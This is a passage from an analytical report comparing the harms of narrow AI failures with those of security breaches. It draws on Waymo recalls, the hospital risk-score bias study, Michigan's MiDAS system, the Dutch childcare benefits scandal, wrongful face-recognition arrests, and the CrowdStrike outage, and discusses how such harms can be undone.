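Crash counts miss failures that happen to hurt nobody. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software could not reliably recognise construction zones and closed ramps on freeways. ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported that every recalled vehicle had the fault, with cases in San Francisco and Phoenix. It was Waymo's fourth recall in 28 months, according to WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026). Waymo issued one of the earlier recalls after a robotaxi drove into a flooded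 road in San Antonio.

Waymo returned to the freeways that summer, and the problem came back. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a post on a car-enthusiast site that describes Waymo's filings, counts eleven incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or injury. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reported that California's motor vehicle department then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". One car had tried to get around a police vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed another recall, but did not yet have a repair.

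Waymo filed a second recall at the same time because of a crash at a junction where police were directing traffic. A robotaxi stopped at an officer's signal, then moved off and hit another vehicle after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

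An earlier fix may also have failed. In late 2025 Waymo updated its whole fleet because its robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses with their lights flashing. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update had worked, since most of the incidents the agency knew of had happened afterwards. NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica.

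The closed-lane incidents had almost no severity but very wide exposure, because thousands of cars shared the fault. The state acted because a road worker could have been hurt, not because of any injury so far. A software update can reach every car within weeks, so such faults should be easier to correct than worn-out brakes. But the repeated trouble with freeways and school buses suggests that installing an update is much easier than making sure it solves the problem.

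### How serious is a typical incident?

One recent study suggests that self-driving vehicle failures usually cause little harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. Of these, 33 were rated "negligible", 39 "minor", three "substantial" and none "severe".

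The known deaths show that these ratings don't measure physical harm. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that neither the 2016 death of a Tesla driver using Autopilot nor the death in Tempe was rated "severe". Neither is among the three "substantial" incidents, so both must be in the two lowest categories. The "substantial" incidents are a case involving the Waze navigation app and wildfires, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its software, and a 2023 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

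This is because the ratings came from a database field for impact on national security. Abraham and colleagues used it as a stand-in for severity, giving each incident 1, 3, 10 or 50 points, from the lowest category to the highest. The 75 incidents total 180 points. Moving the two deaths into the "severe" category would raise that total by about half.

The news reports behind the database are also a poor guide to how often self-driving cars crash. Abraham and colleagues compared the database's monthly counts with the collisions that companies must report to California and found a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell together perfectly. NHTSA's reports better support the view that the typical incident is minor, since Mengesha and colleagues note that most of them describe property damage rather than injury.

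Comparing crashes with breaches requires putting a dollar value on death, which is uncomfortable but common in government. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at more than $13 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, one death is about as bad as the mean breach in Cyentia's data, $14 million, and more than twenty times as bad as the median. A dented bumper costs far less than even the $83,000 median in Verizon's insurance claims. The 14 known Autopilot deaths would come to roughly $185 million over more than five years, about 6% of what the attack on Change Healthcare cost the company's owner in one year. That total leaves out injuries, property damage and every other manufacturer, so it indicates the scale only roughly.

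### Compared with human drivers

All the figures so far are for gross harm, meaning the harm that happened while the software was driving. Net harm subtracts the harm that would have happened without it. Suppose a fleet of robotaxis injures 100 people in a year, so its gross harm is 100 injuries. If human drivers would have injured 400 people on the same trips, the fleet has prevented a net 300 injuries. If the passengers would otherwise have taken a train, and five of them would have been hurt, the fleet has caused a net 95 injuries.

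The breach figures should be compared with the gross harm from self-driving failures, because they measure gross harm too. The cost of a hospital breach, for example, isn't reduced to account for patients whom electronic records have saved. Net harm matters more for deciding whether to allow robotaxis at all, since a technology can have a worrying list of failures and still be an improvement.

Whether self-driving cars look safer than human drivers depends on which incident rate is used. Abraham and colleagues divided the news-based incidents by test miles in California and got 1.67 per million miles, slightly below a human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. Mengesha and colleagues calculated a rate of 5.4 for 2025, more than twice the human rate. Neither comparison is fair, because the news database misses most minor collisions and includes incidents outside California that the test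 miles don't cover, while companies have to tell NHTSA about many small bumps that human drivers would never report to the police.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, tried to compare self-driving cars with human drivers more carefully in a peer-reviewed study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with human crash rates for the same cities and similar roads and vehicles. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused any reported injury, set off an airbag or were suspected of causing a serious injury.

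The biggest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions. Those with a reported injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Kusano and colleagues found no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse.

These differences are too large for chance to explain, but a confidence interval doesn't account for a badly chosen baseline. Police never hear about some crashes that injure people, so the researchers had to raise the human injury rate by an estimated amount. The airbag comparison is a useful check because it doesn't depend on that correction. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo's own researchers wrote the study using the company's mileage data, although the crash data came from its reports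 to NHTSA.

The study also covers only the roads Waymo was using before it opened its freeway service to the public, so it can't show how Waymo compares with human drivers at closed freeway lanes, where its software failed in 2026. It is good evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people on city streets, but it doesn't show whether they kill fewer. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that robotaxis have not driven far enough for anyone to know.

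### Why deaths take so many miles to compare

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet produces very few of them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, started from the American average at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has a true death rate *r* per mile, its chance of driving *N* miles without a death is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−rN)

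To be 95% confident that the fleet's death rate is below the human average, this chance has to be 5% or less when *r* is set to the human rate. That requires *N* to be about 3/*r*, or 275 million miles without a death. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026. Over that distance, a fleet with the average human rate would be expected to cause about 2.2 deaths, but would still have about an 11% chance of causing none.

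Estimating the rate accurately takes far longer. With *k* events, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√*k*, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 events. At 5.4 incidents per million miles, the whole industry would record 96 minor and major incidents in about 18 million miles, or roughly five weeks at the industry's 2025 pace. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 47 years at the same pace. A safer fleet would need longer because it would have fewer deaths.

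The national average isn't the ideal baseline either, since it includes fast rural roads, where crashes are more often fatal. Researchers also have to decide which deaths to count. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The crash involved a robotaxi, but the robotaxi did nothing to cause it. The expected total is only two or three deaths, so including or excluding one such case could change the conclusion.

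A total of miles driven over many years also combines different software and driving conditions. Waymo changes its software often and keeps moving into new cities and onto new kinds of road, so a good record from one year may not apply to its cars the next year.

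## How much harm do biased and mistaken classifiers cause?

A classifier's mistake can do anything from delaying a payment to putting someone in jail for months, and one faulty system can make thousands of mistakes before anyone notices. Nobody knows the total harm, because these mistakes can be harder to detect than a car crash. A wrongly refused applicant, for example, may receive only a rejection letter. The best evidence therefore comes from a few cases that courts, parliaments or researchers have examined closely, and these are probably worse than average.

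### From a score to an accusation

A classifier is software that sorts cases into categories. Typically it computes a score, such as the estimated chance that an insurance claim is fraudulent, and flags every claim whose score is above a threshold. The insurer chooses the threshold, and a lower one catches more fraud but also flags more honest claims.

Suppose an insurer receives one million claims and 1% of them are fraudulent. Its classifier flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 2% of the legitimate ones.

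| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 27,800 | 972,200 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier is right about 97.8% of all claims, but 71% of its accusations are wrong. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the fraud does. If *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *t* the share of fraud that the classifier catches and *f* the share of honest claims that it flags, then:

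share of accusations that are correct = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For half of the accusations to be correct, the insurer would have to get *f* down from 2% to about 0.8%.

If each wrong accusation costs the claimant $5,000, the total is $99 million. That is about seven times the mean loss from a breach in Cyentia's data, although each claimant's loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit. The harm would depend on what the insurer does with a flag. There is hardly any if an investigator reads the file and clears an honest claimant the next day, but if the flag stops the payment automatically, all 19,800 people have to dispute the decision to get their money.

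The errors can also affect some groups more than others. Suppose a minority group makes up a quarter of the honest claimants, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of them but only 1% of everyone else. The classifier still makes 19,800 wrong accusations, but 12,375 of them, nearly two-thirds, are against the minority. An insurer that checked only the overall error rate would miss this disparity.

Skewed data can produce this result. If investigators used to look for fraud mainly in one neighbourhood, the insurer's records will contain more known fraud from there, and a model trained on those records will give people who live there higher scores. Removing race from the data may not help, because an address alone can predict a person's race fairly accurately (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, 2018).

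Equal treatment is also hard to define. Loftus and colleagues describe a test called calibration, which requires a prediction to be equally reliable for every group. Another test, equalised odds, requires people with the same true status to have the same chance of each prediction, whatever their group. Suppose 1% of claims in one group and 2% in another are fraudulent, and the classifier catches 80% of the fraud in both. If 29% of flags are correct in each group, the classifier must wrongly flag 2% of honest claims in the first group and about 4% in the second, which violates equalised odds.

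Except in special cases, such as perfect prediction, no classifier can pass both tests. This was the problem in a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. The news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS failed equalised odds and accused its maker, Northpointe, of racial discrimination. Northpointe replied that the score was calibrated.

### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

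A classifier can also be biased because its designers chose the wrong thing to predict. American hospitals use risk scores to find patients who would benefit from extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined one widely used commercial algorithm. It used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict the cost of their care the following year, which its designers used as a proxy for need.

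The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its extra-care programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

The score predicted cost with almost no racial bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They suggest several reasons, including difficulty in getting to a doctor and lower trust in the health system. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

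To estimate the effect on who received care, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A hospital could not have achieved quite that much in practice, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which an algorithm would have to predict. The researchers also trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illness.

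Human review made little difference. Doctors had the final say on enrolment, and 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%.

After seeing these findings, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. That result doesn't show how many hospitals installed a corrected version. New York's regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company in 2019, and in 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that take federal money to look for discrimination in such tools.

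The audit is much better evidence of how many people these tools reach than of how badly they are harmed. By industry estimates, tools of this kind are used to assess about 200 million Americans a year. But Obermeyer and colleagues measured which patients were sicker at a given score, and did not estimate how many people got sicker or died because someone else got their place.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

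From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. A parent who could not prove a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called this an unprecedented injustice and blamed officials, ministers, lawmakers and judges. The government resigned a month later.

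Machine learning was only part of the problem. For several years the tax authority used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications its staff should check, and one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The country's data protection authority found this discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for this and other misuse of nationality data. But officials also ran their own investigations, in which they could treat every customer of a suspect childcare agency as a suspect. Even a perfectly accurate risk model would not have stopped small errors from becoming ruinous debts, because the rule that caused this came from a harsh reading of the law, which the courts upheld for years.

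The number of victims is disputed. By the end of 2025 the recovery office had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications for compensation, according to a letter to parliament on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publications site. The government told the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, that just over €1.7 billion in compensation had been paid by that date. Recognised victims received about €40,400 on average, so there must be roughly 42,000 of them. About 60% received the fixed minimum of €30,000, so the average is a poor measure of what each family lost.

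In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), which relays the report, says that it is based on the accounts of seven people closely involved in the assessments, and that the ministry will not ask for the money back. If these people are right, nearly half of the recognised victims were not victims, and at least €600 million went to the wrong people. NRC also found that senior officials had ignored internal warnings about these errors, and that the errors delayed help for the real victims.

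Compensation is also a small part of the total cost. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that the budget for the whole recovery operation is approaching €12 billion, about seven times the compensation paid by the end of 2025. Sandra Palmen, the minister responsible, hopes to finish by the end of 2027, but thousands of objections are still open. Some parents are also claiming additional losses through a route that opened last winter, according to a letter in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026).

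The scandal also weakened the checks on real fraud. The benefits office stopped its intensive checks in 2020 and began a phased restart only in 2025, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026). The government cannot say how much it loses to fraud and error. It paid out about €20.7 billion in benefits in 2024, so even a small increase in fraud would have been expensive.

### Michigan's fraud system

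Between 1 October 2013 and 31 August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a software system called MiDAS decide by itself that people had obtained benefits by fraud. The system looked for mismatches between what claimants and their employers had reported, and could treat a claimant's failure to answer a questionnaire as evidence of fraud. It seems to have relied mainly on fixed rules rather than a trained model, but it still counts as narrow AI here.

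The state acknowledged that 93% of the fraud findings made without human review were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. That is much worse than the 71% in the insurance example. By the time of that report, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false, and it was still checking. MiDAS also searched claims as far back as 2007, so some people had to defend themselves over payments from six years earlier.

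The harm came quickly after an accusation. The state seized wages and tax refunds without due process, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). The state also admitted that it had automatically added large fines and had failed to have anyone double-check the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024). The rules were bad, but the agency's managers let the system punish people without having staff review their cases.

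Claimants sued in 2015, but a judge did not give final approval to a $20 million settlement until January 2024. It covers about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that the state will refund them more than it wrongly took.

Many more people were affected than the 3,000. The agency first estimated more than 40,000, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), but the state's Supreme Court set limits that kept some of them out of the settlement. One woman objected to the settlement because the administrators had denied her claim. An earlier settlement had offered other help, and a lawyer in that case expected more than 35,000 people to have their fraud findings reversed, many with a refund.

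### Arrests after a false face match

Police in the United States have wrongly arrested at least 16 people because of mistaken face recognition matches. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project gave that count in September 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represents one of the 16, had counted 15 in June in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

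The harm to each person can be severe. US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 over bank thefts in North Dakota, where she says she had never been. She spent more than five months in custody before prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve. By then she had lost her home, car and belongings, according to the complaint described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

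Face recognition is machine learning, but police decide whether to arrest someone. Fargo police had Lipps arrested after a mistaken match, and Lipps's lawsuit alleges that a detective there relied on the match alone. Police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing else supported it.

Courts are beginning to require evidence beyond a face match. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the case once he showed he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the constitution forbids arrests based on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. The ruling does not decide who wins the suit.

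Sixteen is a small number for a whole country, but the true number is almost certainly higher. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in 2021 and spent six months in jail, but the ACLU did not describe her as the fourteenth known case until April 2026. People may never learn that a face match led to their arrest. In Britain, the police inspectorate found that forces do not record how they use the technology, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Without these records, nobody can work out how many searches end in a wrongful arrest.

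Error rates can also look reassuring when they use the wrong denominator. In a 2026 trial, police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces and received 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. The police reported this as an error rate of 0.0009%, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. But nearly 4% of the alerts were wrong, and that figure would matter more to someone an officer has just stopped. None of the eight incorrect alerts is known to have led to a wrongful arrest.

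### Rejected job applicants

Hiring software reaches far more people than any of these systems, but the evidence that it causes harm is weaker. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday, a business software company, and received no offers. He sued Workday, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and the judge did not decide whether it does.

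Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period. If the software wrongly rejected one in 10,000 of those, it made 110,000 errors. These would not add up to 110,000 lost salaries, because when an employer with one vacancy turns down the better candidate, someone else gets the job. The total loss may be modest, but the unfairness may be large, especially if the same people are rejected every time. Similarly, each place in the hospital programme that went to a healthier patient was one that a sicker patient did not get.

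### Why the harm goes unnoticed

Each person sees only one decision, which makes biased errors hard to detect from an individual case. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of honest people in one group and 1% in another, an auditor who looked at 500 honest people from each would expect about 25 wrong flags in the first group and five in the second, which is an obvious difference. A single claimant, or a lawyer with a single client, cannot tell whether a flag was bad luck, a reasonable suspicion or part of a pattern.

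The organisation may not notice either, because the software runs normally and payments go out. A rise in fraud findings can even look like success. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. In the hospital study, the algorithm passed the standard accuracy check, which compared predicted costs with actual costs. Only researchers who could also see patients' health records found the problem, and few outsiders get that kind of access to a commercial product.

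Incident databases are little help, because they mostly collect news reports. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, which cover incidents annotated by CSET's researchers, show race as the most common basis for unequal treatment, with 43 incidents, followed by sex with 21. Only seven of the annotated incidents were in finance and insurance, compared with 82 in information and communication, although banks and insurers make automated decisions about people all the time. Incident counts also don't show how many people were affected, since a single entry might be one offensive reply from a chatbot or 40,000 false accusations.

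Organisations rarely add to the public record. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found an official response from a developer or user of the system in only 48 of the database's 962 incidents. The editors began labelling such responses only in 2023, but even among incidents added since then the share was just 5.8%. The paper also found tentative signs that harmed organisations get a fuller response than harmed individuals. This would make diffuse harm still harder to see, since its victims are nearly all individuals.

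### What money leaves out

The dollar figures don't capture much of what the victims lost. Lipps could sue for the value of her car, but money can't give her back the five months she lost. Kimberlee Williams lost her job because of her arrest and was still trying to recover five years later, according to the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. Unequal treatment is also wrong in itself, even for a Black patient who missed a place in the hospital programme and stayed healthy.

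Lost trust is harder to demonstrate. The Dutch government does not know how many people avoid claiming benefits for fear of having to repay them. An estimated 3% of eligible households do not claim childcare benefit, compared with 12% for the healthcare benefit, so there is no obvious sign of mass avoidance. But some families may be claiming while worrying about repayment, which these figures don't measure.

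### Compared with stolen personal data

Security breaches such as the one at Change Healthcare can also cause many people small harms. The amounts organisations later paid give a rough idea of the difference in scale.

| Case | People | Amount | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax breach | About 150 million consumers | Over $1 billion in penalties | About $7 |
| MiDAS settlement | About 3,000 claimants | $20 million | About $6,700 |
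| Dutch benefits scandal | About 42,000 recognised parents | Just over €1.7 billion | About €40,400 |

The amount paid per affected person was about a thousand times larger in Michigan than in the Equifax case, and several thousand times larger in the Netherlands, but the Equifax breach affected thousands of times more people. The payments are only a rough guide to the harm, because the Dutch minimum was a political choice and the Equifax penalties did not all go to consumers.

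Harm from a data breach is also harder to trace than harm from a mistaken classifier. Most people whose data leaks have no identifiable loss, while a few suffer identity theft. If one in a thousand of the 150 million consumers in the Equifax breach later lost $1,000, the total would be $150 million, but hardly any of them could prove which breach was responsible. When a state wrongly labels someone a fraudster and takes their wages, the harm is immediate and it is clear who caused it, though the victim may not know that thousands of other people received the same accusation.

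## Are the worst cases equally bad and equally recoverable?

The worst cases in both fields are severe, but in different ways. Security breaches have caused some of the largest documented financial losses. Narrow AI has played a part in events that killed or threatened many more people than breaches have, although how much it contributed is usually hard to establish. How much people can repair depends mostly on what was lost and how soon somebody noticed, and only partly on whether there was an attacker.

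### How one fault causes many losses

The largest losses often occur when many people depend on the same thing and it fails for all of them at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Suppose 1,000 companies each run software that has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and each failure costs $1 million. The expected total loss is $10 million a year whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, about ten companies have a failure in a typical year, and there are almost never more than 25. If all the companies run the same program and it can only fail for all of them at once, each year has a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss.

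Most real cases fall somewhere in between. With *n* companies, a failure probability *p* and a correlation *ρ* between any two companies' failures, the spread of the total is:

standard deviation = √( *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] )

For the 1,000 companies, this gives 3.1 failures if *ρ* is 0 and 99.5 if *ρ* is 1. A correlation of 0.01, which no single company would notice, raises the figure from 3.1 to 10.4.

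Some malicious code spreads by itself. The Slammer worm of January 2003 copied itself from one database server to the next, and at first the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. It reached about 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. NotPetya entered companies through a shared supplier's update and then also spread by itself.

A developer may install a faulty driving model in thousands of cars, but the model doesn't copy itself. The developer knows which cars have it, whereas nobody had a list of the computers that the Slammer worm would reach.

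On 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan, some in the middle lane of a fast ring road. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). A column on a Chinese news portal, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives a less certain account, in which the cars lost their connection to Baidu's servers and this triggered a rule that each car stop where it was. The column also mentions several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck for nearly two hours.

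Stopping is often the safest response for one car that can't determine how to proceed, but it is much less safe when a hundred cars stop together on main roads. The safety rule of stopping made them all fail in the same way. It is unclear what share of Baidu's Wuhan fleet stopped, because the Los Angeles Times puts the fleet in the hundreds and Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, puts it at more than 1,000.

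### The CrowdStrike outage

The 2024 CrowdStrike outage was a much larger common-mode failure, and it also had no attacker. CrowdStrike's software monitors computers for signs of intrusion. On 19 July, the company sent its Windows customers an update to the rules for spotting suspicious behaviour. The new rules were written for 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Earlier tests and updates hadn't exposed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st input. The new update checked for a specific value, so the program tried to read data that didn't exist, which crashed both the program and Windows.

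CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's figures in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, but it included computers at hospitals and airlines. Withdrawing the update did not repair these machines. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, and technicians often had to fix them one at a time.

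The machines came back fairly quickly, but the financial losses were large. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97% were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation. Delta Air Lines alone claimed $500 million in losses, according to This Week Health's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages*. Parametrix, a firm that models cyber losses for insurers, estimated $5.4 billion in direct losses for the largest American companies. That is about half the White House estimate for NotPetya, and it excludes smaller companies and the rest of the world.

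The outage was neither a breach nor a failure of narrow AI. CrowdStrike uses machine learning to detect attacks, but the faulty rules were separate from it. The outage is relevant because a company can send out a faulty AI model just as quickly. CrowdStrike now releases such updates to a small group of machines first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. This precaution would work equally well for driving software.

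### When many firms use the same model

A shared model can also fail without crashing. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when many organisations rely on the same algorithm to make decisions about people. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of reliable borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten will refuse a reliable borrower is one in ten billion, but if the lenders share a model, it is one in ten.

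Lenders don't need to share a whole model to give the same people wrong answers. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested systems on standard fairness datasets and found that those trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same people. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups, so an auditor who compared only group averages could miss much of it. Because the experiments used standard datasets, they don't show how often real applicants get the same wrong answer everywhere.

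Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than any alternative available to a single firm. If one firm's algorithm underrates a strong job candidate, a second firm using the same algorithm will repeat the mistake, while a firm using a different one may recognize her ability.

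Raghavan has since argued that monoculture is less harmful than many critics believe. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. In their example, three candidates apply to two firms that hire one person each. A given candidate has a one in three chance of missing out whether the firms use the same random ranking or each have their own. With a shared ranking, the candidate comes last in 2 of the 6 possible rankings, and with separate rankings, the candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 combinations.

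Their argument is convincing for hiring, but it depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Banks don't have a fixed number of accounts to give out, and benefits agencies don't have to accuse a fixed number of people of fraud. If every bank used the same faulty fraud model, more honest people could end up without an account. Hedden and Raghavan accept that several different algorithms together contain more information than one. A single system that combined them could do at least as well, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether anyone could build it in practice.

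Monoculture may also make recovery easier. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination is simpler to find and remove when one algorithm produces all the results. Using different models need not reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that make different predictions about individual people.

### What an attacker changes

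An accident happens only when the wrong conditions occur by chance, whereas an attacker can wait for them or create them. Suppose a factory has two independent safeguards, each out of order 1% of the time. When a random fault occurs, there is about a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are out of order. An intruder who can see the state of the safeguards can wait for that moment, and one who controls them can switch both off. Similarly, ransomware gangs often delete a company's backups before locking its files.

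Attackers can also time an attack to do the most damage. About an hour before Russia's invasion on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers disabled much of the Viasat satellite network in Ukraine, which the Ukrainian military was relying on for communications.

Attackers also adapt to repairs. In March 2017 Microsoft patched a serious Windows flaw. The WannaCry worm exploited it in May on machines without the patch, and NotPetya used it again in June, along with stolen passwords that let it reach patched machines too. After CrowdStrike corrected its mismatch, nobody was looking for a way around the correction, and CrowdStrike says this failure cannot happen again.

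But victims can negotiate with attackers, which they can't do with a software fault, and attackers sometimes limit the harm they cause. A gang that locked the computers of Ireland's health service in May 2021 handed over the key within a week without being paid, though the service still took about four months to restore its systems.

An uncorrected fault can also cause the same accident wherever the same conditions arise. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down if a single sensor indicated that the plane was about to stall. False readings led to a crash in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia less than five months later, which together killed 346 people. That is several times the estimated death toll from six years of ransomware attacks on American hospitals. The software followed a simple rule and wasn't AI in any useful sense, but a trained model installed in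 every aircraft could also fail repeatedly in the same way.

### What people can undo

The amount of harm to undo depends on how long a failure lasts. If a system harms *h* people a day, and its operators take *D* days to notice and *C* days to stop it, the number harmed is:

people harmed = *h* × (*D* + *C*)

CrowdStrike's update did damage much faster than Michigan's fraud system, but for only 78 minutes, whereas the fraud system made mistakes for 23 months. Crashed computers are also much easier to notice than wrongful accusations.

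Security breaches differ from each other in the same way. Criminals who want a ransom have to tell the victim what they have done, while spies prefer to stay hidden. The spies who broke into the US Office of Personnel Management, which holds records on federal employees, had been inside for about a year when the agency discovered them in 2015.

| Damage | Repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Locked or deleted files | Restore a backup | Lost working time and anything newer than the backup |
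| A flaw in many copies of a program | Install a patch or update the fleet | Copies that never receive it, or a repair that doesn't work |
| A wrong automated decision | Reverse it and pay compensation | A job, home or months of freedom already lost |
| A stolen password | Change it | Whatever the thief did with it first |
| A stolen medical record or fingerprint | None | The thief can keep the copy indefinitely |
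| A death | None | Compensation can help only the family |

The spies took background records on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million of them. The agency could offer victims credit monitoring, but it couldn't replace their fingerprints. The breach was one of the least recoverable on record, even though nobody has shown that most of the victims were directly harmed.

Reversing an AI system's decisions can also take years. The Dutch government was still compensating parents in 2026 for accusations that had stopped by 2019. It could do this only because it had records of the people it had accused, whereas an employer may keep no useful record of why its software rejected someone.

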